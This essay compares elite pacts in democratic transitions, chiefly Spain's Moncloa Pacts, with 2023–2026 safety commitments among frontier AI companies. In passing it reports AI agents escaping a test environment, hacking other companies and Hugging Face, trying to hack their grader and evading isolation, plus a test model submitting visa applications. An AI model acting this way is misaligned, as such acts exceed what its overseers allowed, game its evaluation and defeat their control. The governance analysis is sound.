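# What elite pacts in democratic transitions suggest about binding agreements among frontier AI developers

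## What an elite pact is and why rivals sign one

An elite pact is an agreement among a few rival leaders that limits how each uses power and guarantees each one's vital interests. Vital interests are the things a party will not give up in a bargain, such as its safety, property, organisation or chance to compete. Political scientists took up the idea in the 1980s to explain how some dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America had ended without civil war or revolution. Rulers in those countries negotiated the change of regime with their opponents, a process scholars call a pacted transition. Spain after the death of General Francisco Franco in 1975 is the standard case. Poland and South Africa later took broadly similar routes.

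The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence now face a broadly similar problem. Many people inside them think the race between them may have to slow, but no company is willing to slow down alone. How much the history of pacts can help them depends on what a pact is and why earlier rivals signed one.

### The definition

The most influential definition of an elite pact comes from the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who compared transitions from authoritarian rule in a 1986 book. In their definition, a pact lets "a select set of actors" redefine the "rules governing the exercise of power" on the basis of "mutual guarantees" for the signatories' vital interests (quoted in Encarnación 2003, *The Legacy of Transitions*).

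The "select set" is a small group of party leaders, generals, and heads of business associations or unions who can speak for their followers and keep them in line. A small group can negotiate in secret, which makes concessions easier. Spain's reformers and opposition leaders began with private dinners, later known as the "restaurant agreements". According to Encarnación, they had settled the basic design of the new institutions before anyone voted. O'Donnell and Schmitter wrote that pacts move a country towards democracy by undemocratic means.

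A pact is more than a division of spoils because it sets rules for how the signatories may behave from then on. They typically renounce violence, promise not to call in the army or mobilize crowds against each other, and agree to settle later disputes by negotiating again. Some pacts run for a fixed term, while others last only as long as every signatory continues to consent.

Each side has to guarantee that it will hold back some of its power to hurt the other, in return for the same guarantee. The Spanish left gave up its plans to overthrow the regime and establish a republic, and accepted a king. Franco's former officials legalised parties and trade unions, dismantled the state-run labour organisation and granted limited self-government to Catalonia, Galicia and the Basque country. Neither side got its first choice. The right called the result an agreed reform, and the left called it an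 agreed break with the past.

O'Donnell and Schmitter sorted pacts by what the parties bargain over. In a military pact, a leader within the regime restores basic rights and allows some public debate over policy. In exchange, moderate opponents promise not to turn to violence, claim office too quickly or punish officers for past abuses. In a political pact, the leaders of competing parties divide posts among themselves, keep certain issues off the agenda and exclude other parties. A well-known example is the Pact of Punto Fijo, which Venezuela's party leaders signed in 1958. An economic pact covers wages, prices, property and the rights of unions and employers. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought economic pacts were the hardest to carry out, because a union leader or the head of an employers' association may sign in good faith and then find that the members ignore the deal. They also warned that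 real transitions usually mix the three types, as Spain's did.

A pact differs from a contract, a treaty and a surrender. If one party to a contract cheats, the other can sue. The signatories of a pact usually can't, since they are often still bargaining over the constitution that the courts would apply. Unlike the parties to a treaty, they are factions inside one country rather than states. In a surrender, one side has already lost and takes the terms it can get. O'Donnell and Schmitter did not expect pacts in that situation, because rulers in disarray have little left to bargain with. Nor did they expect pacts when rulers were strong enough to dictate terms and so had no reason to bargain.

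It is harder to distinguish a pact from a cartel. Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, which raises their profits at their customers' expense. Adam Przeworski, in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), feared that pacts could become "cartels of incumbents against contenders", with a few parties benefiting from a system that newcomers cannot enter. Encarnación, who quotes the warning, accepts that something like this happened in Venezuela and Colombia but argues that it did not happen in Spain, where the governing party that organised the pacts had almost disappeared five years later. A pact need not become a cartel, but the clauses that reduce conflict can also protect the people who wrote them.

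### Why rivals sign

Leaders who expect to win outright have little reason to accept limits. In a 1970 article that shaped much of the later work, Dankwart Rustow argued that democracy tends to follow a long, inconclusive struggle that ends when leaders on each side settle for rules none of them had wanted. O'Donnell and Schmitter described the same deadlock as mutual dependence, in which rival groups can neither impose a solution on each other nor do without each other.

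Deadlock alone does not produce a pact; the regime must also be divided. In an early paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Przeworski argued that no compromise can emerge while a regime stays cohesive, and that this is why most dictatorships known at the time had fallen only in war. Compromise becomes possible when some members of the ruling group look for support outside it. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, describes O'Donnell's classification of the groups involved. The regime divides into hardliners, who want no change, and softliners, who will negotiate. The opposition contains moderates, who will also negotiate, maximalists, who refuse, and opportunists, who supported the regime until recently and hope to gain from its decline. A pact is in practice a deal between softliners and moderates, both of whom have people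 on their own side who would rather fight. This can help softliners, who often cite the danger of a hardliners' coup to seek better terms.

Mainwaring cautions that strikes and protests can create or widen the split inside a regime, and that some rulers open up only to limit their losses. Soto Carmona (2017), in *Los pactos en las transiciones democráticas*, likewise argues that until the election of June 1977, pressure from society drove events in Spain and party leaders sometimes lagged behind.

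A stalemate can also last for decades if both sides find it bearable. Fear of something worse is usually what ends it. In 1989, John Higley and Michael Burton used the term "elite settlement" for the rare occasions when warring elites quickly and deliberately compromise on their deepest disputes. In their account, the leaders have already fought a costly conflict that nobody won, and then a crisis threatens to restart it. England in 1688–89 is one of their examples. Spain fits this account well enough. Soto Carmona lists the fears that moderated everyone's behaviour there: the memory of the Civil War, doubts about what the army would do, terrorism, the economic crisis and, for some, the strength of the Communists.

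Uncertainty about the future also gives rivals a reason to sign. Przeworski argued in 1991 that parties who do not know how strong they will be under the new rules prefer rules that protect the loser, since they may lose. Spanish party leaders had good reason to think this way. By Encarnación's figures, the governing Union of the Democratic Centre held 47.1 per cent of the seats in parliament after the 1977 election and 3.1 per cent after the 1982 election. The Communists, the strongest opposition party under the dictatorship, won only 5.7 per cent of the seats in 1977.

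In Mainwaring's less flattering account, many rulers opened the system because they wrongly expected to win the elections that followed. President Banzer of Bolivia did not think he was beaten when he began an electoral transition in 1977. A leader's motive for signing probably matters once he loses, because a cautious leader will value the pact's guarantees, while an overconfident one will only then realize what he gave away.

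### The Moncloa Pacts

In October 1977 Spain had an elected parliament but no democratic constitution, and it was in an economic crisis. Inflation had reached 17.7 per cent in 1976 and was still climbing. Hernández Beltrán (2002), in *Educar en tiempos de transición*, records one deputy's warning that either the democrats would end the crisis or the crisis would end democracy. Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez, a former Francoist official, led the largest party but had no majority. The historian Mercedes Cabrera, in *Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (2011), argues that the election gave him the standing to act on the economy, but that its result and the depth of the crisis forced him to seek agreement.

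He invited the leaders of the parties in parliament to the Moncloa Palace, his official residence in Madrid. They accepted the outline of a deal within two days, on 9 October, and signed the full economic agreement on 25 October. The ten signatories, listed in Presidencia del Gobierno's *Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (1977), the official edition of the text, included the Socialist Felipe González and Catalan and Basque nationalists. Manuel Fraga, who had been a minister under Franco, also signed, as did Santiago Carrillo, whose Communist Party had been illegal until that spring. Fraga did not sign the accompanying political agreement. No union or employers' association signed either agreement, although the central bargain was about wages.

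Under that bargain, each company, public or private, could raise its total wage bill by up to 20 per cent in 1978, or 22 per cent including seniority and promotions. The government aimed to limit the average rise in consumer prices that year to 22 per cent, though the signatories assumed that prices would have risen by about 30 per cent over 1977. Spanish pay deals had tended to follow past inflation, but the pact tied them to expected inflation. Workers would therefore keep their purchasing power only if inflation slowed as planned, and they had to commit before they could know whether it would.

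Two clauses dealt with that risk. The wage limit could be reopened if prices rose by more than 11.5 per cent in the first half of 1978, not counting increases due to the exchange rate, world energy prices or exceptional conditions in farming. A company that broke the limit would lose its state credit and tax relief. If union demands had caused the breach, the government could also allow the company to dismiss up to 5 per cent of its staff.

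In return, the government made many promises to the left. It would raise pension spending and state investment by 30 per cent each in 1978, with the largest pension increases going to the smallest pensions. It set aside 60 billion pesetas for unemployment insurance and 40 billion for a school-building programme that was to create 700,000 places. It also promised a progressive income tax and a permanent wealth tax. Under the political agreement, only a judge could seize a publication, detainees would have a lawyer from the moment of arrest, military courts would lose much of their jurisdiction over civilians, and adultery would no longer be a crime. Most of this depended on later legislation. The signatories set deadlines for many of the reforms, and the education ministry had to report to a parliamentary committee every quarter on the new schools. However, the text sets out detailed penalties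 only for breaking the wage limit.

The results were uneven in the way this would suggest. A year later the Communist deputies wrote in the parliamentary bulletin, Cortes (1978), that the outcome on wages and prices was good, but that the government had carried out the measures meant to transform the country only in part or not at all. They blamed this mainly on the lack of any body to monitor the agreement. The Socialist Aymerich, in *El fin de los pactos de la Moncloa*, also accused the government of failing to comply and thought it in no position to ask for a renewal. The Communists and Aymerich opposed the government and had every reason to complain, so their accounts need some discounting. Still, the pattern they describe is plausible, because wage rises show up in company accounts within months, while a promised reform can be held up in a ministry for years.

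Encarnación looks at a longer period and judges the pacts more favourably. Inflation fell from 25 per cent in 1977 to about 14 per cent in 1982. (The 25 per cent is an average for the year; the 30 per cent in the pact compares one December with the next.) Parliament passed a tax reform, and social spending rose from 9.2 per cent of national output in 1975 to 13.9 per cent in 1986. The Communist-led union federation, Comisiones Obreras, praised the pacts as a historic agreement. How much of this to credit to Moncloa is hard to say, since unions and employers negotiated five more pacts between 1979 and 1986 and the Socialists governed from 1982. The strongest claim for the pacts is political. Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo, who signed in 1977 and later became prime minister, told Encarnación that he found it hard to imagine the constitution of 1978 without the experience of compromise at Moncloa.

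### The AI companies and their race

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. As of December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta is another large American competitor. Chinese companies are some months behind and release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

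Some of the people building these systems have become alarmed by them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their concerns in July 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and had warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They said that no company could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

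The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies can each slow down or keep racing, and score the outcomes for one of them from 3 (best) to 0 (worst). It gets 3 if it races while its rival slows, 2 if both slow, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows while its rival races. Racing scores higher whether the rival slows (3 instead of 2) or races (1 instead of 0), so both companies race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. The two lowest scores are debatable, because a company that expected the race to end in catastrophe might see little difference between slowing alone and racing too.

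However, falling behind would be expensive. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and its technical lead, and Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down.

The literature on pacts doesn't cover frontier AI developers, so any comparison is an inference. These companies do seem to share two of the motives that brought Spanish politicians to the Moncloa Palace, fear of a shared disaster and real uncertainty about who will win. A stalemate is harder to find. Spain's left and right had learned over forty years that neither could get rid of the other, whereas each AI company can still hope that its next model will put it clearly ahead.

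## What frontier AI developers have promised so far

Since July 2023 the leading AI companies have made public promises about safety, some alone and some together at the White House. All are voluntary, meaning no law obliges a company to make them. They could still count as pacts, because the signatories of a pact usually can't sue each other either.

A better test is whether a promise is mutual, limits something vital to the company and comes with a guarantee. Applying this test requires guessing what is vital to a company. The main interests are probably its competitive position and its freedom to keep training better models, followed closely by its trade secrets.

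### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured safety commitments from seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), as the Associated Press reported in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). The commitments were meant to make AI products safe before release. They included having outside experts test models, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files of numbers that hold what a model has learned. Sharing information would help rivals, but no company's duties depended on what the others did. The commitments also did not limit what the companies could build or how fast.

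At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. Each promised to publish a framework naming the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep those risks below set thresholds. A promise not to build a model affects a vital interest. But each company wrote its own framework and applied it to its own models, so a company under pressure could loosen its thresholds without breaking its promise, and none could count on the others to stop at the same point.

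### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, employees of frontier AI companies pressed for something stronger. By 29 July, 1,171 of them had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Axios, which described the petition that month, gave a slightly higher count. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional means "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development is another name for recursive self-improvement.

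The signers asked for the ability to slow down later. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to do so today and that society may need the option to buy time. They did not ask for a slowdown now, and they proposed no speed limit, date or warning sign that would trigger one. They made no promise in the statement about what they or their employers would do.

Many of the signers were senior, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the only chief executive among the twenty names at the top of the list.

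Even so, most of the 1,171 signers cannot commit their companies to anything, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. They look more like the softliners in a divided regime than like O'Donnell and Schmitter's "select set." The parallel is loose because the signers, many of them very skilled, are still building the technology they worry about.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. Common knowledge would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would do better by racing whatever the others did.

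Suppose that in the earlier example, racing while a rival slows is worth 1.5 instead of 3, because the company in front still runs a serious risk of disaster. A company that expects its rival to slow then does better by slowing too (2 instead of 1.5), while one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, where the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. If the signers are as frightened as they sound, the AI race may be closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and signatures from rival companies would be useful evidence of what those companies want. Schulman also hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which the statement did not ask them to do.

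### Amodei's three-step plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Two things had convinced Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. He was also alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, though less severe, incidents, and refused to treat the break-in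 as one company's failure.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in the calls for a pause. He asked what anyone would do with the extra time, since the models of the day were too weak to show the faults that worried people. Present models can deceive their users and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those faults directly. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if companies spent it on safety research.

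His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting access to its work, close to what an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

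Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. This is a real concession, because outsiders who watch a company train its models learn some of its secrets and may report things it would rather keep quiet. But the commitment does not restrict what Anthropic may build or when. Anthropic also did not make it depend on what other developers did, so it is not part of a bargain.

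Common limits on the speed of progress would come much closer to a pact. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. In the terms used for Spain, every company would accept a limit and in return keep its competitive position. So far this is only a proposal, and Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

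Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within hours. Public agreement among rivals is useful because it makes it harder for any of them to claim later that nobody else was interested, but it is still far from a commitment. A company deciding whether to postpone its next model needs to know which competitors will also delay theirs, and it cannot learn that from their praise for an essay.

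### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days later, six companies jointly signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump hosted their representatives at the White House on 29 September and published the accord the same day, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists six signatories. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs AI chips and supplies many of the others. Musk also signed, though reports differ on whether his company was xAI or SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

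The accord recommends four layers of protection. A developer should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test whether they meet safety requirements and block them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should manage those controls, and an external auditor should verify that they work. An independent board committee should oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and see that the company deals with the risks they reveal. Representatives of the six companies are also to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

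Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but a company that breaks it faces no clear penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord is the most pact-like of the promises in form, because a handful of rivals signed one document and the people who signed can give orders inside their companies. But the signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which amounts to six separate duties. If Meta never hired an auditor, Google would lose nothing that the accord protects and would gain no right to drop its own auditor.

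At Moncloa, by contrast, the wage limit could come up for negotiation again if prices rose too fast.

The accord also does not limit anything vital. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices, and none of the four layers caps the speed of development. Even the right controls can fail. In August OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got around an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

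What the companies received is less clear. Basu's summary suggests an unwritten exchange in which companies that police themselves may press ahead without interference. If so, it gives them little security, because the accord leaves room for federal legislation later, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The government's goodwill also would not protect a company against another signatory getting ahead, which is probably what it fears most.

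At Moncloa, Spain's parties agreed on many substantial measures but, as the Communists complained, had no body to monitor them. The accord has almost the opposite weakness, because the American companies have agreed on a team, an auditor and a board committee but on very little for them to monitor. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended, but it isn't the auditor's job to judge whether the company should be training the model at all.

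### What the signatories have done since

In October the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow through on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan reports that the task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards).

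The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned the companies not to notify them late or make inadequate repairs, saying they would not tolerate either. The warning is worded more strongly than anything in the accord, but no one at the October meeting discussed new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

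On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. By the end of the month, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance, so a company that tried to hold the meeting and failed would still have kept its commitment.

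Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. That seems fair, because in September nobody could have said on what day a company would be in breach. From 1 January, anyone can ask Meta or OpenAI who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will look bad next to the other five.

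But the deadlines cover only the easier part of the work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor or set a deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. Many of the Moncloa reforms also had deadlines, and the government still faced complaints about delivery.

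A less conspicuous but possibly more important change is that the task force will now communicate with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, instead of through a separate channel for each. Faisal mentions this only in passing. A shared channel could help the companies learn what the others are doing and, in time, agree on stricter commitments. It could also help them agree on weaker ones and present these to the government as the industry's view, which is the danger Przeworski saw in pacts between established parties.

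None of the deadlines had fallen due by early December, so the accord has no compliance record yet.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

By November Amodei wanted legislation as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and it would regulate the pace of frontier development more generally.

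Speed limits would affect the interests that the accord leaves alone. Setting them by law would also avoid much of the trust problem among American companies, because all of them would face the same limit and a company that complied would no longer have to rely on its competitors' good faith. In that sense legislation would replace a pact among these companies, although they might still have to agree on which law to support. Legislation would do less about foreign competitors.

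Meanwhile Anthropic has acted alone, taking a number of actions that Amodei describes as first steps towards following the proposed framework voluntarily. He says the company hopes to formalise them over time. It has started working with embedded evaluators. He adds that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry, but this overstates the similarity, because an external auditor who checks a company's controls and reports to its board need not have anything like an employee's access to how it trains its models.

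Amodei calls his theory of why acting alone can work the "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice the company is known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

This is one chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, but the mechanism is believable for practices that are easy to copy. A competitor can admit some evaluators or publish a better risk report to win over a talented recruit. The mechanism is less believable for slowing down, because a company that does not copy its rival's restraint gains ground on that rival. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.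 His call for a law suggests that he does not expect setting an example to be enough.

The essay contains one other promise, in principle the largest that any of the companies has made. Amodei considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Stopping would certainly limit something vital to the company. But Anthropic alone would judge whether it had reached that point, with a great deal of money at stake. Its competitors could hardly plan around such a promise, and they have offered nothing in exchange for it.

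### Whether any of these promises is a pact

None of these promises is a pact. The White House accord has the right kind of signatories but almost none of the substance, since no company gives up anything vital and no company's restraint depends on another's. Amodei's proposed common limits on the rate of progress would have that substance, but nobody has signed them. Anthropic gives something up under its own commitments, which makes them more informative than an endorsement, but it made them to the public, and no rival has to do anything in return.

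More hopefully, the companies may be at an early stage, just as Spain's private dinners came well before Moncloa. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly, and one of those meetings has already turned undated recommendations into dated ones in a little over two months. So far, they have tightened only procedure. The agreement would be different in kind if they used a later meeting to accept a limit on how fast they advance, with each company bound only as long as the others kept to the limit.

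## How good the evidence on pacts is, and whether it applies to companies

Anyone who uses the history of pacts to advise AI companies on such a limit relies on three premises:

1. Pacts helped rivals keep agreements they would otherwise have broken.
2. Identifiable features explain why some pacts held and others did not.
3. Those features would work the same way among AI companies.

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether pacts work and why. Nobody seems to have studied whether the answers carry over to companies.

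### Early studies left out the failures

The studies that made pacts famous mostly covered countries that had become democracies. This causes selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that differ systematically from those left out. If a researcher looks only at successes, any feature they share can look like a cause, even if the failures had it too.

The end of communism made the problem hard to ignore. In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, McFaul (2002) counted 28 states that had abandoned communism. Only eight had become liberal democracies, and he argued that even those had not done so through pacts. He writes that earlier analysts had "deliberately ignored unsuccessful cases". Mohamedou and Sisk, in *Reviving transitology*, defend this field of research but accept a related criticism, that scholars had to some extent assumed a transition would follow the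 fall of an old regime, which did not happen in Libya after Gaddafi.

The new cases contradicted some of the lessons scholars had drawn from successful pacts. Scholars had thought a good pact keeps the most divisive questions off the agenda, so a country should not remake its economy and political system at the same time. But after 1989, the countries that reformed their economies fastest also did best at establishing democracy. Scholars had also thought a pact should share out the gains. But as McFaul points out, much of what was at stake in the communist world could not be shared, since an empire either survives or breaks up.

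### Forty-five attempts at a pact

A later cross-national study covers 45 attempts since 1974 to negotiate a way out of dictatorship, including those that failed. An attempt counted if a government in a major political crisis opened talks with its opponents and the two sides met in person at least once. The study excludes talks about civil war or independence, and talks that a foreign power had ordered.

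Of the 45 attempts, 29 led to democracy. Another seven produced a deal but no democracy, and nine failed because one side or the other broke its promises. The author's benchmark for democracy was a rise of 0.15 within three years on an index from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a rise of 0.10.

These cases show how misleading it can be to study only successes. Political parties took part in at least 27 of the 29 negotiations that led to democracy, but also in at least 14 of the 16 that did not, so their presence explains very little about the outcome. Someone who looked only at the successes might have concluded that parties make pacts work.

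By contrast, all 16 negotiations that included trade unions led to democracy, compared with 13 of the 29 without them. If union participation were unrelated to the outcome, 16 negotiations drawn at random from the 45 would all be successes only about once in ten thousand draws. The study also identifies a second route to success, in dictatorships run by a party, when the negotiators included either a well-established opposition party or the Catholic Church. Together the two routes account for 69 per cent of the democratic outcomes. The Church's presence was not enough by itself, since it took part in talks that failed in Congo and Ivory Coast.

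The proposed explanation is that a pact needs opponents who can make both a believable promise and a believable threat. A union has usually bargained with the state for years, outlives its leaders and can keep its members in line, so a government can expect it to honour a deal. If the government cheats, the union can call a strike, which hurts the economy and is harder to repress than a street protest. Earlier scholars had concluded almost the opposite. In McFaul's summary of their work, unions and the left were not supposed to play a major part in a transition.

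The result about unions may reflect a stronger civic life in general in countries with large unions, and there was no data to rule this out. The 45 attempts also don't include crises in which nobody opened talks, so they can help to tell promising negotiations from hopeless ones but can't show whether negotiating is better than the alternatives.

Gary Stradiotto and Sujian Guo compared four types of transition in a 2010 article on 57 democratic transitions and a 2014 book on countries that had become democratic since 1900. In a conversion, the rulers take the lead. In a cooperative transition, the rulers and the opposition act together. In a collapse, the regime falls or its opponents overthrow it, and in a foreign intervention, an outside army removes it. Cooperative transitions led to democracies that lasted longer and scored higher on measures of quality.

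Rulers and opponents can sign a pact in a conversion, where the regime is still in charge, or in a cooperative transition, where the two sides are on an equal footing. In the 2010 article, pacts made in conversions did less well. Earlier scholars may have disagreed so much about whether pacts work because supporters and critics were looking at different kinds.

This is probably the best evidence that negotiating helps, but it isn't conclusive. The data only cover countries that reached democracy, so they leave out talks that collapsed before that point. Dictators also don't decide at random whether to negotiate. Regimes run by a party are more likely to negotiate than regimes run by one man, and they are also more likely to give way to democracy anyway. Other researchers have found that democracies that grew out of mass mobilisation last longest.

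### Whether balanced power explains the results

If pacts work best between equals, the equality itself may explain the stability that follows. Two sides that cannot defeat each other have to live together whether or not they sign anything, so a pact could reflect the balance of power and add nothing to stability. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave this objection some support in 1999, when she argued that pacts did little to explain most transitions because nobody could enforce them after the change to democracy.

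The reply is that power is often balanced where there is no pact, and the results are bad, which would not be expected if balance were enough to settle a country. McFaul gives the examples of Russia and Tajikistan after communism, where neither the old rulers nor their challengers were clearly stronger, and they made no pact and fought until one side won. Angola had a stalemate for decades without a negotiated move to democracy.

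McFaul himself concludes instead from these cases that an even balance of power can tempt each side to believe it will win. He measured the balance by the first competitive elections, mostly between 1989 and 1992, and called a side dominant if it won more than 60 per cent of the vote. Stable regimes mostly emerged where one side dominated. The country became a democracy if that side was the democrats, as in Czechoslovakia and the Baltic republics, and remained a dictatorship if it was the old rulers.

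So balanced power does not produce stability by itself, but it doesn't follow that a pact would have produced it. Showing that would require pairs of countries with a similar balance of power, only one of which made a pact. McFaul can name at most two post-communist countries with balanced power that did, Moldova and perhaps Mongolia. Conroy-Krutz and Frantz (2017) review 34 hypotheses for the American aid agency USAID in *Theories of Democratic Change Phase II*. They call the link between equal power and democracy logically appealing but difficult to test. It is unclear who the competing sides are or how to measure their strength, and some of the evidence goes the other way. They rate the evidence much more highly for the claim that struggles between hardliners and softliners inside the regime shape how a transition turns out.

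The most plausible reading is that a pact helps rivals who already know they can't beat each other, because it gives them rules they can both accept, but that it doesn't lead rivals to realize they can't win. This is discouraging for the AI companies, which have not reached a stalemate.

### What counts as success

Most of this research measures whether democracy followed or lasted, but a company considering slowing down needs to know whether its rivals would keep their word. These outcomes can differ, as they did in Poland. In 1989 the opposition accepted a deal that reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for the Communists and their allies. The vote for the remaining seats then revealed how little support the Communists had, and by McFaul's account none of the concessions lasted. Poland still became a stable democracy, perhaps because the pact failed.

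Conversely, a pact that everyone honours could lower a country's democracy score. According to a policy paper from ERF, a network of economists who study the Middle East, pacts among elites may make a transition relatively smooth but tend to let those elites keep their privileges.

The study of 45 attempts comes closest to measuring whether promises were kept, because the author counted a case as a failure if either side did not deliver the most important guarantees. By that standard, 36 of the 45 attempts (80 per cent) held. That figure probably overstates how often rivals keep their word, since Poland is presumably among the 36.

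Evidence about which terms make an agreement last is thinner still. Mainwaring concluded in 1989 that transitions differ too much for a general model of how they occur. Research on power-sharing, which puts guarantees like those of a political pact into a constitution, had a similar gap. According to *Safeguarding Democracy*, there was little systematic evidence on whether such institutions protect democracy, because most studies after the 1970s were about whether they prevent a return to war. Statistical work has since begun to fill the gap. Rules that constrain leaders help democracies survive in every setting, while guaranteed seats in government for each group help mainly in countries that have recently had a civil war.

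The first two premises therefore have moderate support. Negotiated transitions have a good record, though it is hard to say how much of that is due to the negotiations. The best-supported features are an organisation that can both keep a promise and punish a breach, and firm limits on what leaders may do.

### How AI companies differ from political parties

No published work seems to apply the research on transition pacts to AI companies. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) perhaps comes closest. It argues for "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy, a term from legal scholarship for agreements between people who support the same policy for different reasons. The paper proposes them as a way to unite people worried about AI's near-term problems with those worried about its long-term ones.

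Such an agreement helps people who disagree about why they should act. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman already agree that AI development needs to slow down. But they still need a reason to trust each other to slow down.

For the effect of the differences between companies and political parties, there is only inference to go on.

No higher authority could enforce the deal that the leaders made at Moncloa. American AI companies have a government that could turn a promise into law or punish a company for breaking it. That makes agreement easier within one country, although competition law also restricts what rivals may agree on. American and Chinese companies have no such authority in common.

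Companies also answer to investors, which probably makes agreement harder. Party members may forgive a leader who makes concessions for the sake of peace, but an investor who bought shares expecting the company to beat its rivals has less reason to. An investor with money in several AI companies, though, might not mind much which one leads.

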